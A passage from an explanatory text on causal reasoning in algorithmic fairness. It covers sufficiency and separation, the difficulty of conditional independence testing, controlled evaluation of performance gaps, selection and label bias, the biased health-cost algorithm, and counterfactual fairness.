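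However, separability cannot arise in every causal structure. Under outcome shift, the features are independent of the group, so they contain no information about it. Under label shift, they contain information about the group only through the outcome. In the clinic, group a makes up 71% of ill patients and 38% of healthy ones, so under label shift no test result, however detailed, can raise the probability that a patient belongs to group a above 71%. If the features identify group a more reliably than this, they must be related to the group other than through the illness, so label shift does not hold and separation is no longer guaranteed.

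The approximation also holds only on average, and it can be badly wrong for people whose features are typical of the other group. If the clue to group membership is right 99% of the time, one patient in a hundred in group b looks like a member of group a. After a positive test, these patients get a score of 0.80, but their true chance of illness is 50%.

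## How far data can show which causal structure is the right one

The table of criteria for the six structures helps only someone who knows which structure applies. A lender's data records features, groups and outcomes, but not which caused which. Hardt and colleagues constructed two populations that have different causal structures but can't be told apart by any test on the outcome, the group and the scores.

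### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, the feature F is an effect of the outcome, as a driving record might be for an insurer or financial activity for a lender. F is independent of the group given the outcome, so this is label shift. Because the groups have different base rates, the most accurate score uses the group as well as F, either directly or through a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Two applicants with the same financial record then get different scores because they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems to be "profiling".

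In the second scenario, the feature is wealth, W, which causes repayment. The groups differ in wealth, but equally wealthy people repay at the same rate in both, so this is covariate shift. The most accurate score uses wealth alone and doesn't seem directly discriminatory, but it violates separation. To satisfy separation, a lender has to adjust applicants' scores according to group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

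The most accurate score seems to deserve a different verdict in each story. Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the two populations match, to show that data cannot distinguish the stories. The algebra is simplest if the group A and the outcome Y both take the values −1 and 1, with Y = 1 for people who repay. The two groups are equally large.

In the first scenario,

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)), and F = Y + noise,

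where the noise has a standard normal distribution. The base rates are 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. Before the lender sees F, the odds that a member of group a repays are exp(2a). By Bayes' rule, observing F = f multiplies these odds by the ratio of two normal densities, one centred at 1 and the other at −1, which is exp(2f). The odds become

exp(2a) × exp(2f) = exp(2(a + f)).

The probability of repayment depends only on the sum a + f, so the optimal score is R* = F + A. This score isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, but 1 / (1 + exp(−2R*)) converts it to the probability of repayment. The best score that satisfies separation is R̃ = F, because any use of the group would make the score depend on A among people with the same outcome.

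In the second scenario, the wealth of a member of group a comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. The distribution's mean is a + 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and a − 1 otherwise. The odds that a person with wealth w repays are exp(2w) in both groups. The optimal score is therefore R* = W, and the best score that satisfies separation is R̃ = W − A.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
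|---|---|---|
| Feature | F, an effect of repayment | W, a cause of repayment |
| Optimal score R* | F + A | W |
| Best score under separation R̃ | F | W − A |

It takes three comparisons to see that Y, A, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both columns:

1. The groups are equally large in both scenarios.
2. Within group a, R* has the same distribution. In the first scenario it equals a + Y + noise, and Y is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) and −1 otherwise. This is exactly how the second scenario generates wealth.
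3. Given R* and the group, the odds of repayment are exp(2R*) in both.

These three facts determine the joint distribution of Y, A and R*. R̃ equals R* − A in both scenarios, so the same facts also determine the joint distribution of all four variables.

A regulator who judges R* by any statistical criterion based on these variables must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, although R* uses the group in one and ignores it in the other. Access to the features hardly helps, because a single dataset can contain both F and W, with W = F + A, and fit both causal stories. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating equalized odds proves whether a score is fair. They recommend using the criterion to find possible problems for domain experts to investigate.

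### A causal definition of the difference

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe the difference between the scenarios in causal terms. They call a variable "resolving" if the group influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions data, for example, choice of department might count as resolving. A score shows unresolved discrimination if some path along the arrows from the group to the score contains no resolving variable.

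Suppose everyone agrees to treat wealth as resolving. In the second scenario, the only path from the group to the optimal score is A → W → R*, which passes through wealth, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the first scenario, the lender computes R* from F and the group, and there is unresolved discrimination because the arrow A → R* bypasses wealth. Since the two scenarios produce the same data, no criterion based on the joint distribution can detect unresolved discrimination in general, even for an optimal predictor.

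The same holds for R̃. If the outcome counts as a resolving variable, R̃ is acceptable in the first scenario, where the group affects R̃ only through repayment, but not in the second, where the lender subtracts the group from wealth directly.

The dispute over whether sex or race can be a cause matters for this definition, which follows arrows out of the group, although it made no difference to the conditional independences in the six graphs. The definition also requires a moral judgment about which variables are resolving. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that departments hostile to women could have been the root of the problem at Berkeley. In that case, choice of department would not excuse a gap in admissions.

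Kilbertus and colleagues also explain how two different graphs can fit the same data. The graphs imply different independences, so one distribution can fit both only if faithfulness fails through an exact cancellation. In the first scenario, a path that avoids W connects the group to repayment, so the graph does not imply Y ⊥ A | W. The independence still holds because W combines F and the group in the exact proportions needed to cancel the remaining dependence.

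Such cancellation would be a strange coincidence in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues note that it readily arises when people design predictors. An optimal score weights its inputs so that, once the score is known, group membership adds no information about the outcome. This is why the group-aware predictor satisfies sufficiency under every graph.

### What the independences settle and what the graph adds

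Sufficiency and separation depend only on the joint distribution of Y, A and R. R* therefore satisfies sufficiency and violates separation in both scenarios, and R̃ does the reverse. Anyone who knows this distribution can check which criterion a score satisfies without knowing the graph.

The graph explains why a criterion holds and predicts whether it will continue to hold. If the base rate in group −1 rises in the first scenario, F still satisfies separation, but F + A no longer satisfies sufficiency, because the lender chose its weights for the old base rates. If the base rate rises in the second scenario because people in group −1 become wealthier, W still satisfies sufficiency, but W − A will generally stop satisfying separation. A lender could not have learned from data collected before the change which score would keep its property.

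If there are no exact cancellations, data can also narrow down the six structures. Each of the four simple ones implies a different independence among X, Y and A, so a lender can test for each. The two complex structures imply none, so these tests cannot tell them apart, but both guarantee the same criteria.

This method works only if the true structure is one of the six. In general, even with faithfulness, the independences identify only a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Kilbertus warns that discovering a causal graph from data is difficult, and that the usual assumptions, such as no unobserved common causes, are hard or impossible to test.

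### Why some of these independences are hard to test

Testing Y ⊥ A only requires comparing the two groups' base rates, and testing X ⊥ A only their features. Testing X ⊥ A | Y is not much harder. Since Y has two values, a clinic can compare the groups' test results among ill patients and then among healthy ones. It can test separation the same way, using scores instead of test results.

Y ⊥ A | X is harder to test if X includes a continuous feature such as income. No two applicants have exactly the same income, so a lender cannot compare members of the two groups at a single value of X. It has to assume that people with similar incomes have similar chances of repaying.

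Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. A test is valid at the 5% level if it wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time under every distribution where conditional independence holds. If the conditioning variable is continuous, such a test also detects real dependences at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than reporting a dependence at random in 5% of cases. This holds for any sample size, and also when the other two variables are discrete, as the outcome and the group are here.

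*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why conditional independence is hard to test. Two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal place of a number C plus separate noise. They are independent given C, because C determines everything they share. But to a tester who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place, they will seem strongly related to each other and unrelated to C. For any real dependence given C, there is some hidden arrangement of this kind that the test could not distinguish from it.

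Nobody expects repayment to depend on the thirtieth decimal place of income, so in practice testers assume that such relationships are smooth. Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on this. Applied to a lender, it has three steps:

1. Predict the outcome from the features.
2. Predict the group from the features.
3. Check whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated.

If Y ⊥ A | X, the errors from good predictions of Y and A based on X are uncorrelated. If members of one group repay more often than their features suggest, the errors are correlated. A test for this correlation is valid in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors, measured against the true conditional means, shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records.

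He and colleagues find that errors in these predictions are the main reason such tests fail in practice. If both models misjudge people with very low incomes, for example, the models' errors will be correlated for those people even if the group is irrelevant to repayment. Adding records to the final step without improving the models makes this worse, because the false correlation looks more significant in a larger sample. In one of their simulations, a related test wrongly detected a dependence 21% of the time when its signal and the prediction errors involved the same features, and 10% when they involved different ones.

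A test that averages over all the features can also miss a real dependence. In the earlier hiring example, group a did better among lawyers and group b did better among accountants by the same amount. The correlation is positive for one profession and negative for the other, and the average is zero. Versions of the test that weight values of X differently can detect such patterns.

A simpler approach is to train one model with the group and one without it, and compare their losses on new data. If the group improves the predictions, it carries information that the features lack. If it doesn't, Y ⊥ A | X may hold, or the model may have failed to use the information.

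Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, is of intermediate difficulty to test. If a score has few values, as the 1-to-10 COMPAS score does, an auditor can compare outcome rates at each value. If the score is continuous, Shah and Peters's theorem applies, so the auditor has to make an assumption, but only about one number rather than dozens of features. Auditors usually sort continuous scores into bins, which can produce false alarms. Within a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, one group's scores may average 0.62 and the other's 0.68, so their outcome rates will differ even if every score is calibrated.

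### Controlled evaluation

Auditors usually compare a performance measure, such as precision or average loss, between groups. Even an optimal predictor can perform differently across groups, so a gap alone does not show its cause. Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled evaluation, which checks whether a gap disappears once the groups are alike in some variable V. V can be the features X, the outcome Y or the score R.

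For a group a, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model that estimates P(A = a | V), the chance that a person with a given V belongs to group a.
2. Give everyone in the whole population a weight proportional to that chance. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a, since P(v) × P(a | v) is proportional to P(v | a).
3. Compute the performance measure on the weighted population.
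4. Subtract the result from the group's own performance. The difference is called T_a.

If the score and the outcome are jointly independent of the group given V, T_a is zero for every performance measure. In that case, Pfohl and colleagues say that V explains the gap. If T_a is clearly different from zero, this independence fails.

In the loan example, the lender approves everyone with a steady income. This includes 57% of the repayers in group b and 71% of the repayers in the whole population. Group b makes up a third of the people with a steady income and 60% of those without one. Weighting people with a steady income by 1/3 and everyone else by 0.6 lowers the population's share with a steady income from 37.5% to 25%, the same as in group b. In the weighted population, the lender approves 57% of repayers, so T_b is zero. In the clinic example, the measure is the share of patients with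 a positive test who are ill.

| | Group b | Whole population | Reweighted to match b on X | Reweighted to match b on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender: approved, among repayers | 57% | 71% | 57% | 71% |
| Clinic: ill, among those who test positive | 50% | 68% | 68% | 50% |

Income explains the lender's gap and the base rate of illness explains the clinic's, as one would expect under covariate shift and label shift.

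Some choices of V turn the procedure into a test of a familiar condition. With V = R, it tests sufficiency. With V = Y, it tests separation. If the predictor is group-blind, V = X makes it a test of Y ⊥ A | X. Pfohl and colleagues work out which variables are guaranteed to explain performance gaps in each structure:

| Structure | Predictor | X | Y | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Group-blind, optimal | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
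| | Group-blind, any | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| | Group-aware, optimal | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| | Group-aware, any | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Label shift | Group-blind, optimal | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| | Group-blind, any | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| | Group-aware, optimal | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| | Group-aware, any | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| The other four | Group-blind, optimal or not | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| | Group-aware, optimal | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| | Group-aware, any | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

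Every group-aware optimal predictor satisfies sufficiency, so its scores explain any gaps in its performance between groups. These gaps can therefore arise only because the groups have different distributions of risk. In the other four structures, neither the features nor the outcome is guaranteed to explain the gaps.

### Simulations with a known structure

Pfohl and colleagues tested the procedure on their simulated data, whose causal structure they knew. Each dataset had two groups and one feature. The researchers predicted the outcome with boosted decision trees, a standard method that combines many small trees.

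In the covariate shift dataset, the feature averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and raised the chance of the outcome in the same way in both. For outcome shift, the feature had the same distribution in both groups, but higher values made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. For label shift, the base rates were 10% and 50%, and the feature averaged 1 among people with the outcome and −1 among everyone else. For presentation shift, both base rates were 50%, but the feature was higher among people with the outcome in one group and lower among them in the other. A seventh dataset was a version of complex causal shift in which the feature almost revealed the group.

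The results generally matched the theory. For group-blind models, reweighting by X removed the gap in logarithmic loss only under covariate shift and in the seventh dataset. Reweighting by Y removed the gap only under label shift, and only for group-blind models. Reweighting by R removed the gap wherever the scores were calibrated within groups.

Adding the group to the inputs lowered the loss in every structure except covariate shift and the seventh dataset. But at a cutoff of 0.5, when it raised the true positive rate, it often raised the false positive rate too.

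The simulations tested the procedure under favourable conditions. With one feature and tens of thousands of cases, both the outcome and the group are easy to estimate accurately. The differences between groups were also large, because the feature pointed in opposite directions under outcome shift and presentation shift. The simulations confirm that the procedure works when the models are good, but they don't show how often it gives false alarms with dozens of features and smaller differences.

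### Income and health coverage in California

Pfohl and colleagues also applied the procedure to their two Californian census tasks, on income and public health coverage. The income task includes working adults, and the coverage task includes people aged 65 or under who earn less than $30,000 a year.

| Group | Income: people | Income: base rate | Coverage: people | Coverage: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
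| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |

"Other" combines American Indians and Alaska Natives with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The base rates alone rule out presentation shift for both tasks, because that structure requires them to be equal across groups.

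The evidence against Y ⊥ A | X was stronger for health coverage than for income. For coverage, reweighting by the features generally did not explain the differences in performance between each group and the population, and the group-blind model violated sufficiency for nearly every group. For income, reweighting explained more of the differences, and the group-blind model violated sufficiency only for the group "Other".

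This agrees with the earlier finding that race and ethnicity improved predictions of coverage more than predictions of income. The claim that features such as education and occupation cause income comes from background knowledge, not from the tests.

With hundreds of thousands of records, even a trivial dependence can be statistically significant, so the size of a violation matters more here than whether a test detects one. Pfohl and colleagues describe the miscalibration as minor in both tasks, so a group-blind score for health coverage violates sufficiency, though perhaps only slightly. They did not use the survey's weights, so the figures may not represent California's population exactly.

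### Poor models and groups that barely overlap

A badly fitted model can pass a controlled evaluation. Under covariate shift, the features explain the performance gaps of any group-blind predictor, however poor. Suppose a lender has few records of people without a steady income and predicts their repayment badly. Group b contains more of these people, so the model performs worse for group b. Part of this gap comes from the model's poor fit, and more records could remove that part. But the whole gap disappears once the lender reweights by income, so the lender may conclude that it reflects a real difference between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues leave separating the two sources of error to future work.

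The tests also depend on overlap, meaning that each group contains people with similar values of V. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains that when a model moves from one population to another, the relation between features and outcome can be compared only at feature values that occur in both. If nobody in group b has a high income, no data can show whether high earners in group b would repay as often as those in group a.

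The paper solves this by defining a shared population of the kinds of people who are common in both original populations, and splitting a change in performance into three parts. One part comes from differences in the outcome between the populations among people with the same features. The other two come from moving between each original population and the shared one. Pfohl and colleagues repeated their simulations with weighting to a shared population and got broadly similar results.

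Their own weights always lie between 0 and 1, so a few unusual people can't dominate the result, whereas they can with weights of 1 / P(A = a | V). But the whole population includes group a, so the procedure partly compares group a with itself. In the first hiring example, 60% of qualified applicants in group a and 40% in group b got an offer. Each group made up half of the qualified applicants, so the population's rate was 50%, only 10 percentage points from group b's. If group b made up 99% of the applicants with the same features, the population's rate would be 40.2%, only 0.2 points from group b's, even though the two groups' rates would still be 20 points apart.

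When the features X nearly reveal the group, as chest X-rays can reveal race, a test that controls for X finds almost no remaining dependence on the group, whatever the causal structure. Controlling for the outcome Y avoids this problem because each group usually contains many people with the outcome and many without it.

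## Biased samples and mismeasured outcomes

The results so far assume that the data cover the whole population and record every outcome correctly, which real data seldom do. A lender learns only whether the people it lent to repay, and a clinic sees only the patients who come. A predictor that is optimal for such data can be wrong about everyone else, and tests on the same data may not reveal these errors.

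### Selection as a common effect

Let S = 1 for people who enter the data and S = 0 for the rest. If entry depends on both the outcome Y and the group A, then S is a common effect, Y → S ← A. The data contain only people with S = 1, so any analysis of them holds S fixed. This can make Y and A dependent, as with the two diseases in the earlier hospital example.

With inputs Z, the best model for the selected data is E[Y | Z, S = 1]. Pfohl and colleagues give a simple rule for when it carries over to the full population: the inputs must d-separate selection from the outcome, so that S ⊥ Y | Z. Bayes' rule shows why, and also what happens otherwise:

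odds of Y in the data = true odds of Y × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, Z) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, Z),

where both odds are for people with the same inputs. If selection is independent of the outcome given the inputs, the ratio is 1 and the model is right about everyone.

Suppose a lender approved past applicants using only the features it recorded, plus some chance. A model trained on the borrowers' repayments then carries over to all applicants. But if loan officers met the applicants and approved them partly on signs of reliability they never recorded, the approved applicants repay more often than rejected applicants with the same recorded features would have. The model will then overestimate how often applicants in general would repay.

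### Missing defaulters and missing repayers

In the loan example, 80% of applicants with a steady income repay and 20% of the others do, in both groups. Suppose half of all defaulters are missing from the data. The ratio is then 2 for everyone, so the odds of repayment double, from 4 to 8 for people with a steady income and from 1/4 to 1/2 for the rest. The scores become 0.89 and 0.33. Both scores are too high, but by the same amount in each group. Among people who score 0.89, 80% repay in both groups, so sufficiency still holds, although the scores are not calibrated.

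Now suppose the data contain all the defaulters but only half of group b's repayers. A group-aware model gives 0.67 to people in group b with a steady income, although 80% of them repay. People in group a with the same income and the same repayment rate still get 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender would reject everyone in group b.

The group-aware scores are calibrated within groups in the selected data, but not in the full population. In the selected data, two thirds of the people in group b who score 0.67 repay. Sufficiency still holds in the full population of this small example, but only because no score occurs in both groups. If group a also contained applicants whose true repayment rate is two thirds, they would score 0.67 too, and people with that score would repay at different rates in the two groups.

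A group-blind model does better here. It gives 0.77 to everyone with a steady income, and 80% of these people repay in each group, so it satisfies sufficiency in the full population. But an auditor who tests it on the selected data finds repayment rates of 80% and 67% at that score and reports a violation. If the lender responds by adding the group to the inputs, the violation disappears from the audit, but the scores of reliable people in group b fall.

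### What each kind of selection preserves

The table below condenses Pfohl and colleagues' results on which criteria a model that is optimal in the selected data is guaranteed to satisfy in the full population. Calibration means calibration within groups, and a dash means that they list no guarantee.

| Selection depends on | Group-aware, any structure | Group-blind, covariate shift | Group-blind, label shift |
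|---|---|---|---|
| X | Calibration | Calibration | Separation |
| A | Calibration | Calibration | – |
| X and A | Calibration | Calibration | – |
| Y | Sufficiency | Sufficiency | Separation |
| X and Y | – | – | Separation |
| A and Y | – | – | – |
| X, A and Y | – | – | – |

In the other four structures, a group-blind model has no guarantee under any kind of selection, just as it had none with representative data.

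The odds formula explains the group-aware column. If selection depends only on X and A, which are the model's inputs, the ratio is 1 and the scores are right. If it depends only on Y, the ratio is the same for everyone. Two people with the same score then have the same true probability, whatever their groups, so sufficiency holds even though the scores are wrong. If selection depends on Y together with X or A, the ratio varies from person to person, and people with the same score can have different true probabilities.

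The same researchers simulated three kinds of selection on their complex causal shift data. They trained models on 50,000 selected cases and tested them on 20,000 cases from the full population. The calibration curves agreed with the table.

- Selection on X kept everyone whose feature was near zero and fewer people further out, down to nobody at a distance of 2.5.
- Selection on Y kept 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it. This doubles the odds, so someone with a true probability of 50% should score about 0.67 in either group.
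- Selection on Y and A kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. People with a true probability of 50% should then score about 0.38 or 0.24, depending on their group.

When selection depends on X, the guarantee covers only the kinds of people who have some chance of selection, a limit the formula doesn't show. In one group the feature averaged −2, so nearly a third of its members lay beyond the cutoff and could never enter the data. A model has to extrapolate to such people. All three simulations concern calibration in a causal structure, so they don't test the entries for label shift.

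### Four missing entries under label shift

All seven entries in the table's label-shift column should read "Separation". The table omits separation for a group-blind model under label shift when selection depends on the group, and Pfohl and colleagues repeat this restriction in their text. But label shift means that X ⊥ A | Y in the full population, so any score computed from X alone satisfies separation there, however it was chosen. A biased sample can lead a clinic to choose bad scores, but it can't change how often the test detects the disease in each group.

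The gap seems to come from the method of proof. The paper starts from separation in the selected data and multiplies by correction factors:

P(R | Y, A) / P(R | Y) = [P(R | Y, A, S) / P(R | Y, S)] × [P(S | Y, R) / P(S | Y)] × [P(S | Y, A) / P(S | Y, R, A)],

where S stands for S = 1. If all three factors are 1, separation holds in the full population. They are all 1 when selection depends on A alone or on A and Y, so this method already supplies two of the missing entries. When selection depends on both X and A, the first factor generally differs from 1. The factors still multiply to 1, but one cannot see this by checking them separately.

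An auditor sees only that first factor. Suppose the clinic loses half of group b's negative test results. Among ill patients in the remaining data, 89% test positive in group b, compared with 80% in group a. Among healthy patients, the figures are 33% and 20%. An auditor who checks these records for separation will find a violation, although the clinic's test works equally well in both groups. Under label shift, this false alarm arises only if selection depends on both X and A. If selection depends on A alone, or on A and Y, the group-blind scores satisfy separation in the selected data too.

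### Wrong labels

Even complete records can contain wrong outcomes. In some datasets, for example, untested patients count as healthy, so a group that doctors test less often looks healthier than it is. Label bias occurs when the errors in recorded outcomes differ between groups.

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, work out when sufficiency for the recorded outcome implies sufficiency for the true one. They assume that errors depend on the true outcome and the group but not otherwise on the features. For a yes-or-no outcome, their result reduces to one line of algebra. Within a group, let u be the share of people with the outcome whom the records miss, and v the share of people without it whom the records wrongly include. If q is the true outcome rate at some score, the recorded rate is

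q̃ = (1 − u) q + v (1 − q) = v + (1 − u − v) q.

If the error rates u and v are the same in every group, equal recorded rates imply equal true rates unless u + v = 1. Sufficiency then holds for both outcomes or for neither. If the error rates differ between groups, each group has its own line relating q̃ to q. Two different lines cross at most once, so a score that satisfies sufficiency for the recorded outcome can have equal true rates across groups at no more than one value.

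Suppose a clinic's records miss 30% of the ill patients in group b and none in group a, and never list a healthy patient as ill. Among people with a calibrated score of 0.56, 56% have a recorded illness in each group. But 56% of those in group a are actually ill, compared with 80% in group b, because 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. Ordinary training tends to produce this result because it favours sufficiency for the recorded outcome.

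Separation is more fragile in one respect, because an audit can find unequal error rates when the true rates are equal. Suppose the clinic's records misstate 10% of all diagnoses, at random, in both groups. Group b has fewer ill patients, so a larger share of its recorded cases are actually healthy people (31%, compared with 10% in group a). The test detects 80% of ill patients in both groups, but among patients recorded as ill, 74% test positive in group a and 62% in group b.

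Zhang and colleagues also propose a training penalty for any link that remains between the group and the true outcome once the score is known. On eight datasets of tables, images and text, it reduced the sufficiency gap by up to 7.2% with no significant loss of accuracy. The method requires an estimate of each group's error rates, which might come from checking a sample of records by hand.

When the error rates are unknown, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend modelling the measurement process and checking how much the predictions depend on the assumptions made about it. In the clinic's case, if the records miss between 10% and 30% of ill patients in group b, a score of 0.56 in that group could mean a true rate between 62% and 80%, a range a doctor might find too wide to act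 on.

Biased labels appear to harm fairness more than underrepresentation does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in its experiments that underrepresenting the disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness if the labels were correct. This fits the table, in which selection on A alone leaves a group-aware model calibrated. Biased labels consistently made models worse for the disadvantaged group, especially in datasets whose features strongly predicted group membership. This is to be expected, because a model can learn one group's label errors separately only if it can tell the groups apart. Even with fairly weak label bias, the disadvantaged group was sometimes better off when it was left out of the training data entirely.

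### Proxies for the outcome

Often the records are accurate but describe something other than the outcome that matters. Courts want to predict crime but have data on arrests. An employer wants to predict good work but has past performance reviews. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal graphs to examine when such a proxy is safe to use.

If the outcome Y causes the proxy P, as crime leads to arrests, the proxy counts as unbiased when P ⊥ A | Y. Equally guilty people would then face the same chance of arrest in every group A. If the proxy causes the outcome, as high blood pressure leads to strokes, the condition is Y ⊥ A | P. In both cases, the features must affect the later variable only through the earlier one.

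When a proxy is unbiased and caused by the outcome, a score that satisfies sufficiency for the outcome also satisfies it for the proxy, so an auditor who finds a violation for the proxy can conclude that there is one for the outcome. The paper leaves open when sufficiency for the proxy implies sufficiency for the outcome. If the outcome and proxy are both binary, this implication holds, by the algebra of wrong labels, whenever the two are related at all, although a weak relation makes violations hard to detect in a finite sample.

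If a proxy is biased, a score that satisfies sufficiency for the proxy violates it for the true outcome, barring exact cancellations. In one simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with a true outcome, a biased proxy and two unbiased proxies, one noisier than the other. A group-aware model trained on the biased proxy passed the test for sufficiency on that proxy. It failed on the true outcome and on both unbiased proxies, and the violation looked smaller on the noisier one. An auditor with a noisy but unbiased measure may therefore detect the violation but underestimate it.

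### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known case of a mismeasured outcome is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that the algorithm predicted health care costs, and that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so cost understates their needs.

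Patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 96th. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest of health policy research, they simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

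Cost reliably measures how much care people use, so a standard evaluation of its validity would have missed the problem, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

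Mhasawade and colleagues used this case to test the effect of correcting a model to satisfy sufficiency for the wrong outcome. They used synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team, which reproduce the structure of the original data and cover 48,784 patient-years. A model that predicted cost without using race violated sufficiency for cost, because white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race to the inputs roughly equalised costs at each score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model without race had overestimated Black patients' costs, which happened to offset part of the error from using cost as the outcome.

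The analysis treats the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health. The count may be biased, because a condition enters the records only once a doctor has diagnosed it. If poor access to care also leads to fewer diagnoses, the true gap in health is wider than either study measured. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy and that it is unclear how to identify a biased proxy without one.

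### Dataset bias in medical images

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) applies similar reasoning to medical imaging. A scan contains traces of disease and features that reveal the patient's group, such as skin colour or the marks of a particular hospital's scanner. A dataset meets the paper's "no-bias" criterion if these group features add nothing to the prediction once the model has the traces of disease.

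A dataset can violate the criterion because groups differ in how common the disease is (prevalence), how it looks on a scan (presentation), or how doctors or software label it (annotation). Each kind of difference can arise directly or through selection. The paper's examples show that each kind can be something a model should learn or something it should ignore.

| Difference | Example a model should learn | Example it should ignore |
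|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease looks in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software that labels X-rays from written reports makes more mistakes in some languages |

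Jones and colleagues stress that data alone cannot distinguish the two examples in each row. In the clinic's records, for example, 20% of group b is ill. That may be the true rate. But the records would show the same rate if half of group b were ill, as in group a, and three quarters of those ill people never reached the clinic. Out of 100 people in group b, the clinic would then see 50 healthy people and 12.5 ill ones, and 12.5 / 62.5 is 20%.

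A group-aware model gives a patient in group b a score of 0.5 after a positive test. This score is correct if 20% is the true rate of illness in group b. If ill members of group b are missing from the sample, the true chance of illness after a positive test is 80% across the whole group, the same as in group a. A clinic that begins screening everyone with this model will then underdiagnose group b.

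Jones and colleagues suggest choosing by imagining the model in a setting without the bias and asking whether the difference would still be there. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use it, and a doctor may even need to supply the patient's age if the scan does not reveal it. Unequal access to skin clinics would be gone, so they suggest collecting more data, rebalancing the groups, or preventing the model from using features that reveal the group. The corrected table supports the last option. If the disease looks the same in every group, a score based only on traces of disease satisfies separation in the full population, no matter how clinic access distorted the sample.

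Differences in presentation and annotation are harder to deal with. When referral policies make a disease look different from place to place, Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data. One can correct faulty labels only under strong assumptions about the errors, and accuracy on the test set means little because its labels contain the same errors. Jones and colleagues suggest relabelling the images with the same diagnostic standard for everyone.

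## Which criterion goes with counterfactual fairness and robustness

When training data are biased, the predictor that fits them best may not be the one a lender or clinic wants. Some researchers therefore look for a predictor that is optimal in a target population without the bias, and have studied whether such a predictor is counterfactually fair or robust. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires that a person's score would be the same had the person belonged to another group. A robust predictor stays accurate when the link between group and outcome changes, as it might from one hospital to the next.

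The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data is generally neither counterfactually fair nor robust, so a predictor with either property is usually less accurate on those data. The corresponding fairness criterion can be demographic parity, separation or sufficiency, depending on how group and outcome came to be linked.

### What counterfactual fairness requires

Let X(a) be the features a person would have had as a member of group a. A score f is counterfactually fair if f(X(a)) = f(X(b)) for every person and every pair of groups. Let X* be the part of the features that group membership does not affect. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove that a score is counterfactually fair exactly when it depends only on X*. They call the property counterfactual invariance because it also applies to attributes such as the sentiment of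 a product review.

The dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause affects which scores count as counterfactually fair. In the loan example, the groups differ in income. If a hidden factor such as family wealth explains the difference, each applicant would have had the same income in the other group, so any score based on income is counterfactually fair. If the group itself affects income, the same score is not counterfactually fair, even though the data look identical in the two cases.

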